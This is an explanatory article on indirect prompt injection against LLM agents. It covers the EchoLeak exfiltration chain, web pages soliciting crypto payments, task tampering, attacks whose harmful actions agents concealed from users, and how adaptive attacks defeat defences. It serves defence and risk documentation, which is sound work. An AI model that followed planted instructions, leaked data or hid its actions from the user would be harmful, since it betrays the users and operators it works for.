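# Indirect prompt injection in LLM agents: identifying, measuring, limiting and documenting the risk

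## Agents, injected instructions and access control: the basic terms

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts instructions in something the software will read while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The model may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. The attack matters most for LLM agents, which are language models that choose a series of actions towards a goal and use tools to carry them out. A planted instruction can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it may make an agent send a confidential file to a stranger or pay a false invoice. No model resists planted instructions every time, so much of the defence consists of limiting what the agent can access and do.

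### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. The text it receives at any one step is its context. On its own a model cannot open a mailbox or move money, so developers surround it with ordinary software and list in the context the tools that this software can operate. The result is a loop:

1. The model reads its context, which holds the instructions of the operator (the organisation that runs the agent), descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of the steps so far.
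2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as read a file or send an email. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs.
3. The surrounding software picks out the tool call and runs it.
4. The same software adds the result to the context, and the model starts again from the longer text.

In a hypothetical example, an invoice assistant at a small company reads the accounts mailbox, looks up purchase orders and makes payments. An employee asks it to pay this morning's invoice from the paper supplier if it matches the order. On the first pass, the model writes a tool call to search the mailbox, and the software returns the supplier's email with the invoice. On the next pass, the model writes a tool call to look up the purchase order. The amounts match, so it writes a third tool call, to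 pay £1,840 into the account on the invoice. The software passes this call to the company's payment program. On the last pass, the model writes a reply telling the employee that the job is done.

The model only wrote requests, and conventional programs carried them out and communicated with the bank. The supplier's email entered the same context as the employee's request, as the same kind of text. That email is untrusted content, which means any text or image reaching the agent that could have been created by someone other than its user or operator. Calling the email untrusted doesn't imply any suspicion of the supplier.

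Early agents needed little more than this loop. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a test application that gave OpenAI's models tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and keeping notes. For GPT-4, they only had to describe the tools in an opening prompt and give direct instructions. For an older model, they added ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. Agents in 2026 use the same loop, but run for far longer and with many more tools.

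### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was told to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to do something else, which the model obeyed. A longer prompt that warned of trick instructions in the text and told the model to keep translating also failed. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name.

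Willison had in mind SQL injection, an older attack on programs that send commands to databases in the query language SQL. A careless programmer inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a username, directly into a prewritten command. A visitor can then type a "username" that ends the intended command and adds another, which might delete a table. Developers were building applications on GPT-3 in much the same way, by joining their own fixed instructions to whatever text the user supplied.

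SQL injection has a good remedy. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the username separately, so the database treats the username only as data. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current model architectures.

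The early attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker wrote to the model themselves. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. People soon got it to disclose its instructions, and one user got it to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The startup suffered some embarrassment, but the bot could only post replies, and everyone could see whose tweets had prompted them.

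Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker never talks to the model. The attacker leaves instructions where an application is likely to retrieve them when an unsuspecting user makes a request. In one test, the researchers placed instructions in an HTML comment, a part of a web page's code that browsers do not display. When Bing Chat, the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, was allowed to read the page on screen, it read the comment along with the visible text and followed the instructions. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks could work, not how often they do. Their attempts on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, for instance, depended heavily on the surrounding code and were much less effective in larger applications.

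The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines, uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where an agent acts on the planted text. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent "to take unintended, harmful actions". If a planted instruction only makes a chatbot give a slanted summary of a web page, that is still indirect prompt injection, but "hijacking" does not fit well because the chatbot has taken no action.

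### Jailbreaking is a different problem

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to defeat the rules that a model's maker trained into it. A typical method is to invent a fictional scene in which the model plays a character without restrictions. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complains that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes him as reserving "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text.

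The invoice assistant could be subject to all of these attacks. An employee who talks it into revealing the operator's confidential instructions has used direct prompt injection. An employee who gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken the underlying model. Indirect prompt injection occurs if a supplier's email contains an instruction to replace the bank details on file and the assistant complies while an employee is asking about something else. The employee is then a victim of the attack.

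The difference affects the choice of defence. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaks, because the request itself is recognisably dangerous. An injected instruction may ask for something that this training doesn't teach the model to refuse. Updating a supplier's bank details, for example, is ordinary office work, and the problem here is that the request came from someone with no authority to make it.

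A jailbreak can also be delivered through indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but complied when the prompt arrived indirectly. Documents also use the terms differently. The security non-profit OWASP groups jailbreaking with prompt injection in its 2025 list of the main risks to LLM applications, according to *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a guide from the AI testing vendor Promptfoo. A vendor that claims to have reduced "prompt injection" may therefore mean jailbreaks typed by users, which would be little evidence of how an agent handles a hostile email.

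### Access control, least privilege and the confused deputy

Access control is the set of rules, enforced by software outside the model, that determine which data an agent can access and which actions it can take. The idea is decades older than agents, and an office file server shows how it works. Maria, who works in accounts, tries to open a salary spreadsheet that only the personnel department is allowed to read. To enforce that rule, the server's operating system looks up her account, finds that she does not belong to personnel, and refuses the request, however she phrases it.

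The same questions apply to the invoice assistant, which requests a payment of £1,840 to a bank account. The rule allows payments only to accounts in the company's supplier register, and the payment program checks the account number against the register before it releases any money. Even if an attacker has full control of the model's output, the model can only write a request, and the payment program will reject it if the account is unlisted.

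A line in the operator's prompt telling the model never to pay unknown accounts is one more instruction in the context, alongside the attacker's. The model might follow either, so the line is not access control.

The usual principle for deciding how much access to allow is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set this out in 1975 as a design principle for computer systems in general. For example, an assistant asked whether an invoice has arrived must be able to read the mailbox, but it doesn't need to make payments. If it lacks that ability, no email can induce it to make one. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, whereas a programmer knows which files a payroll program will open. This makes it tempting to grant an agent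 every permission it might conceivably need.

Even well-drawn permissions don't prevent the problem that computer security calls a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described an incident with a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the computer's billing records. A user with no right to alter those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

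Indirect prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. Suppose a dishonest supplier in the company's register sends an email that induces the assistant to pay for goods nobody ordered. The supplier has no access to the company's payments, but the assistant does. The payment program receives a request from a permitted program to pay a permitted account, so it pays. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with a test application that was allowed to read the user's address book and send emails. An instruction planted in one incoming email made the application send the same instruction to other people.

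One fix for the compiler is to check whether the user who named the file has the right to write to it. The equivalent check is harder for an agent because, by the time the model writes a tool call, its context may hold text from half a dozen people, and an ordinary tool call doesn't record whose text led to it. Least privilege doesn't solve that problem, but it does reduce what an outsider can do through the agent.

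### The NIST documents, and why some of them say "SI"

Two NIST publications supply much of the official vocabulary for managing these risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), now under revision, is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: Govern (set policies and assign responsibility at every stage), Map (establish what a system is for and what could go wrong in its setting), Measure (test and track those risks) and Manage (decide how to respond to them and act on it). SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, including access control. Private companies may choose whether to use it, but a federal standard, FIPS 200, requires US agencies to select controls from it for their systems other than national security systems. NIST is also preparing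 control overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system, and two of the five it has proposed concern agents. In October 2026 it renamed that project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because President Trump, in an executive order of 29 September 2026, had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, and that it gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. The "Agentic SI Systems" in a draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November are therefore AI agents, and the term does not imply superhuman ability. NIST has not changed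 its older publications, so both abbreviations remain in use.

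## How text in an email or web page comes to direct an agent

### One sequence of tokens

Before each step, software joins everything in a language model's context, including text from the operator, the user and outside sources, into one long text. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Every earlier token can affect which token comes next.

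The invoice assistant's input begins with the company's instructions and the tool descriptions, followed by the employee's request and then the supplier's email. Model makers put markers at the start of the operator's instructions, the user's turn and the result of a tool call, and they train the model to give more weight to text after some markers than after others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned from examples how much weight to give the text after each one. The file server that refused Maria the salary spreadsheet looked up her account, whereas a model can only go by text, which may misstate who wrote it.

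Attackers make planted text look as if it came from a more authoritative source. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents in a public competition. The strategy with the highest success rate was to plant text that resembled the model's own reasoning.

Agents often need to follow instructions in retrieved text, so training a model to ignore all of them would not solve the problem. A supplier's emailed invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number with the payment, and a good assistant will do so. The same email may also contain a request that the supplier has no authority to make, and nothing in the token sequence distinguishes the two.

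### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C argued that it is dangerous to assume prompt injection can be cured in a similar way to SQL injection. The name encourages that assumption because it was taken from SQL injection. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and he wrote the article for security professionals who know web applications well.

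A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending data, such as a username, separately from the command. This works because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction for a programmer to enforce. David C writes that training, marking and detection all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete remedy.

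David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could repair Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, but developers can only make a model's confusion rarer and limit the damage when it happens. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for a language model. An engineer who thinks of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will look for the one product or coding practice that fixes it, and may then connect the agent to the payment system with too much confidence.

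Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, see more continuity with the past. Their paper adapts a response to NIST from Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of people. They point out that computers have long kept instructions and data in the same memory, and that each generation of platforms has had its own trouble separating them. They regard agents as perhaps the most severe case so far, because plain text now functions as program code, and text that a model generates at one step can act as an instruction at the next. Their history differs from David C's but supports the same practical conclusion about relying on the model alone.

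### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with the help of their organisation's own material. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and adds relevant passages to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't use an organisation's Copilot, but they can send its employees email. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that this was enough to steal data. They called the attack EchoLeak, and its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the chain of failures:

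1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts does not flag them.
2. The email sits in the mailbox. It is long, with sections on common office topics such as leave and staff induction, and the instructions appear in each section. This raises the chance that Copilot will retrieve one of them.
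3. The employee asks Copilot about such a topic. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and both enter the context.
4. The model follows the planted instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer. A filter should remove external links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
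5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The browser accepts images only from an approved list of domains, which excludes the attacker's server. The list does include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, and the attacker has routed the image address through it.
6. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, whose log now contains the stolen information as part of the requested address.

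Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee clicked on nothing. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that also began with an email but required the victim to click on a link. A researcher discovered that attack in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

Steps 5 and 6 are familiar web security failures. Step 4 was new, because text from outside the organisation caused the model to go through information from inside it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". Copilot could read both secrets and a stranger's text, and the page displaying its answers could contact the internet, so Copilot did not need to be able to send email or change files for the attack to work.

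Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published, and reported no known exploitation against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The flaw is good evidence that a commercial product with several layers of protection could leak data in this way, but not that criminals had exploited it.

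### Web pages that ask for payment

Attackers have also used web pages. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An agent with access to a means of payment visits the page while doing something for its user, the page's text enters the context, and the model may write a tool call that sends the money. This chain is shorter than EchoLeak's because the attacker receives the money directly and needs no hidden channel for stolen data. The attacker also doesn't need to choose a victim in advance, since any agent might visit the page. Unlike the EchoLeak email, these pages were on the open web, which shows that people were trying the method but not how often an agent paid.

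Closing the route EchoLeak used to take data out did not stop similar leaks, which have continued through other routes. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported weaknesses in Salesforce's agents that exposed customer records through prompt injection. The data could leave through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Looking up a name sends that name out, so an attacker who controls a domain can receive data spelled out in the names. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack on Rovo, an agent for Atlassian's office software. Work tickets and internal documents reached the attacker's logs even though the organisation had controls on web search. In December 2026 Fadilpašić, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more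 zero-click methods for taking data through Copilot, collectively named ReLeak.

### Seven routes into the context

Any text that reaches the context can carry an injection. The route determines who can plant it and how far its effects can spread.

| Route | Who can plant text there | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The attacker can pick the victim, and the text can wait in the mailbox until a later question brings it up |
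| Web page | The site's owner, advertisers, people who post comments or reviews | One page can reach many agents, but the attacker usually can't choose which |
| Document | Whoever wrote the file or can edit it | A colleague may pass the file on, so that it arrives from a trusted sender |
| Code repository | Contributors, often including strangers who propose changes | The agent can usually run commands, and other people may later run the code it writes |
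| Tool description | Whoever supplies the tool | The text is in the context before the agent has read anything else, and it affects which tool the model picks |
| Stored memory | Whoever wrote the material from which the agent made its note | The effect carries over into later sessions, even after someone deletes the original |
| Another agent | Anyone who can influence that agent | The text arrives as a message from a partner, and the receiving agent may have wider permissions |

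An otherwise trustworthy source may contain a small part that an outsider controls. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the attacks were placed in review and message fields, code comments, descriptions of proposed code changes, and the sidebars and adverts of web pages. A company that trusts a website's owner may therefore still be exposed to attacks from the site's advertisers.

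Tool descriptions, stored memory and other agents are easier to overlook, because they look like parts of the system. Li and colleagues note that plug-ins in the open-source assistant OpenClaw run inside the central program and inherit its privileges, so a hostile plug-in supplier may not need to trick the model at all. Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that stored memory was among the targets when four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. If the invoice assistant reads an email containing a false statement about a supplier's bank account and saves the statement as a note, it may act on that note months later, when nobody remembers the email.

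The confused deputy problem can extend across several agents. Suppose one agent reads incoming mail and has no access to payments, while a second agent makes payments at the first one's request. To cause a payment, a hostile email only has to influence the first agent's message to the second. Li and colleagues describe this as privilege escalation through a chain of agents. They add that responsibility becomes hard to trace because no single agent made the whole decision.

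### Replacing the task and altering it

In most tests of indirect prompt injection, the planted text replaces the user's task. For example, an agent told to summarise emails forwards a confidential file instead. An attack can be more effective if it keeps the user's task but changes the result. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering in *Beyond Instruction Override*.

In one case, a marketplace's agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims in the submitted evidence that the refund should be $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer overpays by $175, even though it is doing the task the user set with the tool the task requires.

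The buyer does not have to give the agent a command, so Zhang and colleagues define an injection as planted content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The buyer could invent a company rule that adds repair costs, warn that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback, or claim that the system can't process a lower amount. But if the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. The same distinction applies to the invoice assistant when a supplier writes that the total on the purchase order excludes a delivery surcharge. The supplier may ask for the surcharge, but the company's records determine whether it is due.

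The researchers built 90 such cases in simulated office, software and marketplace settings. They kept the harmful outcome of each case fixed, varied the argument for it, and ran the attacks on five models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. Stating the attacker's desired outcome worked in 15.0% of runs, false claims about the current situation in 18.6%, and false claims about the rules in 21.2%. These differences are modest, but each user request named the source the agent should treat as authoritative. Office requests seldom include this, and without it an agent would have less to check a false claim against.

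### Hiding the attack from the user

A user who sees only the final answer may never learn that something went wrong. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of its source. The employee saw, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Dziemian and colleagues had competitors attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it, meaning that its final answer passed a check for signs of the attack. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and planted text in a marketing message makes the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that otherwise looks normal. When an attack caused the harmful action, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer also passed the check in about 53% of cases, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 (both models are from 2025). The competitors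 could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers know.

Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. Network monitoring can also miss an attack. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a crafted email caused the agent to send inbox data to an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the agent's own servers, so it might not appear in any log on the victim's side.

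### Training, marking and detection

Developers have three main ways to make the model itself harder to mislead. The most ambitious is to train it to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, puts system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and the results of tool calls. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for applying it. Let B be the set of responses that higher-ranking instructions still allow, and C the set that would satisfy the next instruction down. If B and C overlap, the overlap becomes the new B. If they don't, the model should ignore the lower instruction and leave B unchanged.

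Researchers taught this rule to GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, by using a second model as an attacker. The attacker wrote low-ranking messages that conflicted with a higher instruction, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program then graded GPT-5-Mini's responses, and the model learned from the grades. The share of prompt injections it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed OpenAI test set, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The training reduced general ability only slightly, though GPT-5-Mini's win rate fell from 71% to 66% when its chat answers were compared with those of an older OpenAI model.

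The rule has a gap even if a model follows it perfectly, because it applies only when instructions conflict. A supplier's request to update bank details may contradict nothing that the company or the employee has said. The operator can exclude such a request only by anticipating it and forbidding it.

A simpler defense is to mark retrieved text, as Microsoft's Spotlighting does with special delimiters that the prompt explains. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the attacker's words don't come last in the context. Developers can add both to an existing agent without retraining the model.

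Detectors check the model's input or output. Usually a detector is a smaller model that classifies text as safe or suspicious, like the classifier that EchoLeak evaded. Some systems remove the suspicious passage, and others block the whole input. MELON, a more elaborate detector, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls, the retrieved text probably caused them.

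### Attackers who adapt to the defence

These defences can appear almost complete when tested on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, against attackers who could adapt. In most of the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. One version trained the attacking model on its successes, and another kept the most promising texts and varied them. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in a competition.

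Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. The adaptive search produced very different success rates.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
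| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detection | 71% |
| MELON | Detection by a second run | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

These percentages don't measure the chance that one hostile email will work, because the search could try many texts and learn from each failure. Against the detectors, it also received their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues gave it ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since the test conditions varied. The results still undermine any claim that a defence stops prompt injection. In an earlier test by Zhan and colleagues, adaptive attacks bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each, according to *Beyond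 Pattern Matching* (2026).

Training against an attacker that adapts works better than training on a fixed collection of attacks, though the evidence comes from a narrower problem than agent hijacking. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after its new training, with bounties for success. The tasks were simple conflicts between instructions, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN. Attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the output. These rates fell even though attackers made about 52 attempts per task after training, up from 33. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, which is a useful gain for a company that receives a few crude attacks a year. But when the researchers trained an attacking model specifically against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacking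 model's success rate kept rising as its training continued, though more slowly with the output check.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds that tried to make commercial models disclose protected information. These were direct attacks, so the attacker saw every reply. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so they would have passed a test of fewer than 247 rounds.

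An attacker who plants text in an email usually can't see how the agent responds, but can practise on their own copy of a commercial product or on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 sample attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks worked, depending on the model.

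Subtler attacks can get past defences even without being adapted to evade them. In the task-tampering cases, Spotlighting reduced the average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%, and repeating the user's request reduced it to 10.4%. Among the defences that left the agent able to do most of its work, a detector that removed suspicious passages did best, with a rate of 6.6%. This detector was much better at catching a stated goal, where 2.4% of attacks still succeeded, than a false statement about the current situation, where 12.1% did. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to get past a separate detector, and the same weakness remained. A sentence such as "the authorised total is $1,074.99" looks like the information the agent is supposed to read, so a detector strict enough to remove it would also remove a good deal of legitimate correspondence.

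The three approaches are still worth using because they stop many careless attacks and make skilled ones harder. Detectors are also easy to install. But none of the approaches offers a guarantee, because each depends on how a model interprets text that an attacker can rewrite, and no finite set of tests covers every rewriting. An evaluation that fails to break a defence therefore does not prove that the defence is secure, as Nasr and colleagues point out.

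In the 500-round campaigns, a filter on the output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. But such a filter needs something definite to look for, such as a secret password. A refund that is $175 too high looks like any other refund unless something outside the model compares it with the order record.

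## What NIST and other frameworks say, and why they turn to access control

Official guidance on AI risk has moved towards checks outside the model, such as comparing a refund with the order record, though its language is more tentative than the advice practitioners draw from it. NIST's general framework covers how an organisation finds and records a risk. NIST's later publications on generative AI describe indirect prompt injection and ways to reduce it, but NIST has not yet published the controls it plans for agents. Practitioners have therefore built part of the case for limiting an agent's access themselves, using these texts and experiments.

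### What it means to map a risk

In the AI RMF, mapping a risk means identifying it in the setting where people will use the system and recording its likelihood, its potential harm and the controls that already apply. Measuring and managing the risk both depend on this record. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), mapping should also tell an organisation enough to make a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system. NIST expects most organisations to start with Map after setting up their governance, but it allows other orders. It also asks them to keep the map up to date as the system and its setting change.

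The NIST framework lists outcomes that an organisation achieves when it handles its risks well. Three of them matter most for planted instructions.

An organisation meets MAP 4.1 by having, following and documenting "approaches for mapping AI technology and legal risks of its components", including third-party data and software. An agent's components include the model, the tools, any plug-ins and the database from which it retrieves documents. Because the outcome calls for an established procedure, a company that examined its invoice assistant once but has none for the next plug-in would fall short.

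Under MAP 4.2, the organisation identifies and documents "internal risk controls for components of the AI system", including components from other companies. It must list the controls, but the wording sets no standard for them to meet. If a component has no controls, "none" is an acceptable entry and may be the most useful one in the list. A model vendor's assurance that its model resists injection is also worth recording, but it is hard to count as one of the organisation's own controls.

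MAP 5.1 calls for organisations to document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", beneficial as well as harmful. NIST lists the system's expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders and other data as possible evidence. For indirect prompt injection, this evidence is much better on magnitude than on likelihood. EchoLeak showed what an attacker could take, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost anything. Hijacking rates from competitions come from attackers who could see the agent's responses. An organisation therefore has to give the source of any likelihood figure it records.

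Suppose the company with the invoice assistant maps the risk that a supplier's email will redirect a payment. For MAP 4.1, it names the model, the mail connector and the payment program, and says who reviews each when it changes. For MAP 4.2, it lists the payment program's check against the supplier register as a control and notes that the mail connector has none. For MAP 5.1, it writes that anyone with the mailbox address could attempt the attack, that nobody has yet measured how often it would work, and that without the register check a single success could cost as much as the largest payment the assistant can make. The company then compares the entry with the risk tolerance it set under MAP 1.5.

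None of the Map outcomes mentions prompt injection. NIST, which is now revising the framework, released it in January 2023, a month before Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Reading MAP 4.2 as requiring a defence against hostile emails is therefore an interpretation of a general text. It is a reasonable one, since the outcome is meant to address gaps such as an unrecorded weakness in the mail connector.

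### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the AI RMF to one setting or technology. NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and discusses prompt injection under information security. It defines indirect prompt injection much as Greshake and colleagues did, and adds that researchers had already used it to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely.

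The profile gives little advice on what to do about prompt injection. NIST attaches numbered suggestions to the framework's outcomes, and none of those under MAP 4.1 or MAP 5.1 mentions prompt injection. Most of the suggestions under MAP 4.1 concern training data, personal data and intellectual property. Two are still useful for agents. One is to connect new policies on generative AI to the organisation's existing governance of software and IT, where someone is already responsible for access control. The other is to set up a warning for when a system enters a new domain in which earlier assumptions may fail. An assistant that at first only answers questions about invoices and later gains the power to pay them has arguably entered a new domain, even though the model and the mailbox have not changed.

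Under MAP 5.1, NIST suggests red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and profiling the threats that arise when a system interacts with content. These suggestions don't name prompt injection, but one under the Measure function does, and it also calls for red-teaming.

This is partly because NIST prepared the profile with a public working group that concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges that the suggestions mainly address those four subjects. In the profile, "provenance" mostly means tracing whether a picture or text came from an AI system and who has altered it since, whereas someone defending an agent against injection needs to know who wrote the text that is about to influence a tool call.

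### The taxonomy of attacks

NIST's fullest published treatment is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last updated in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker needs to control (NIST, 2025). Indirect prompt injection requires only "resource control", the ability to change a document, web page or other resource that the model will read while it works. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or its training data, or even an account on the application.

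NIST compares the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection. This is compatible with David C's warning, which was against expecting a similar fix.

The injection cases described so far involve stolen data or corrupted decisions, which NIST classes as violations of privacy and integrity. Its taxonomy also covers attacks on availability, which stop the system from doing its job. Planted text can give the model a long task to finish before it answers, tell it not to use one of its tools, or make it write output that the next program cannot process. An email that stopped the invoice assistant from looking up purchase orders would leak no data and cost the company no money directly, but invoices would go unpaid until somebody noticed.

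The taxonomy also includes an attack that extracts information from the user. In a demonstration that NIST cites, an attacker planted instructions for a chatbot to persuade the user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then passed to the attacker. The name was not in any system the chatbot could access, so a review of its permissions would not have found it.

Like the research literature, NIST covers training the model, detecting injections, and filtering or marking the retrieved text as mitigations. It writes that because none of these gives full protection, designers may build systems "with the assumption that prompt injection attacks are possible" wherever a model is exposed to untrusted input. It suggests, for example, using several models with different permissions, so that the model reading a stranger's email cannot make payments, or letting a model deal with doubtful sources only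 through a well-defined interface. For the invoice assistant, that interface could be a program that passes on only the invoice number, date and amount from each email.

NIST puts the same idea more strongly when it discusses direct attacks. It says designers can assume that a model "can and will produce malicious output" if it is exposed to malicious people, and can plan for the possibility that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. These passages are the nearest that AI 100-2 comes to recommending access control for agents, but they are worded as options ("may" and "can"), and NIST does not list the permissions an agent should have. NIST also says that the taxonomy deliberately leaves out how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system given such attacks. AI 100-2 is therefore good support for the claim that a careful designer plans for injection to succeed, but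 weak support for any particular rule about what an agent may do.

The 2025 edition has only two paragraphs on agent security and describes research on the subject as still in its early stages. A draft successor, SP 2400-102, has been open for public comment since 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old title and builds on the earlier series, but NIST describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations. It has a separate index of attacks on agents, so that a risk record or a contract can cite one precisely. Entries may change after the comment period ends on 18 December 2026. The draft is still a taxonomy, which NIST intends to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides, which will have to set out what an organisation should do.

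### The overlays for agents are still missing

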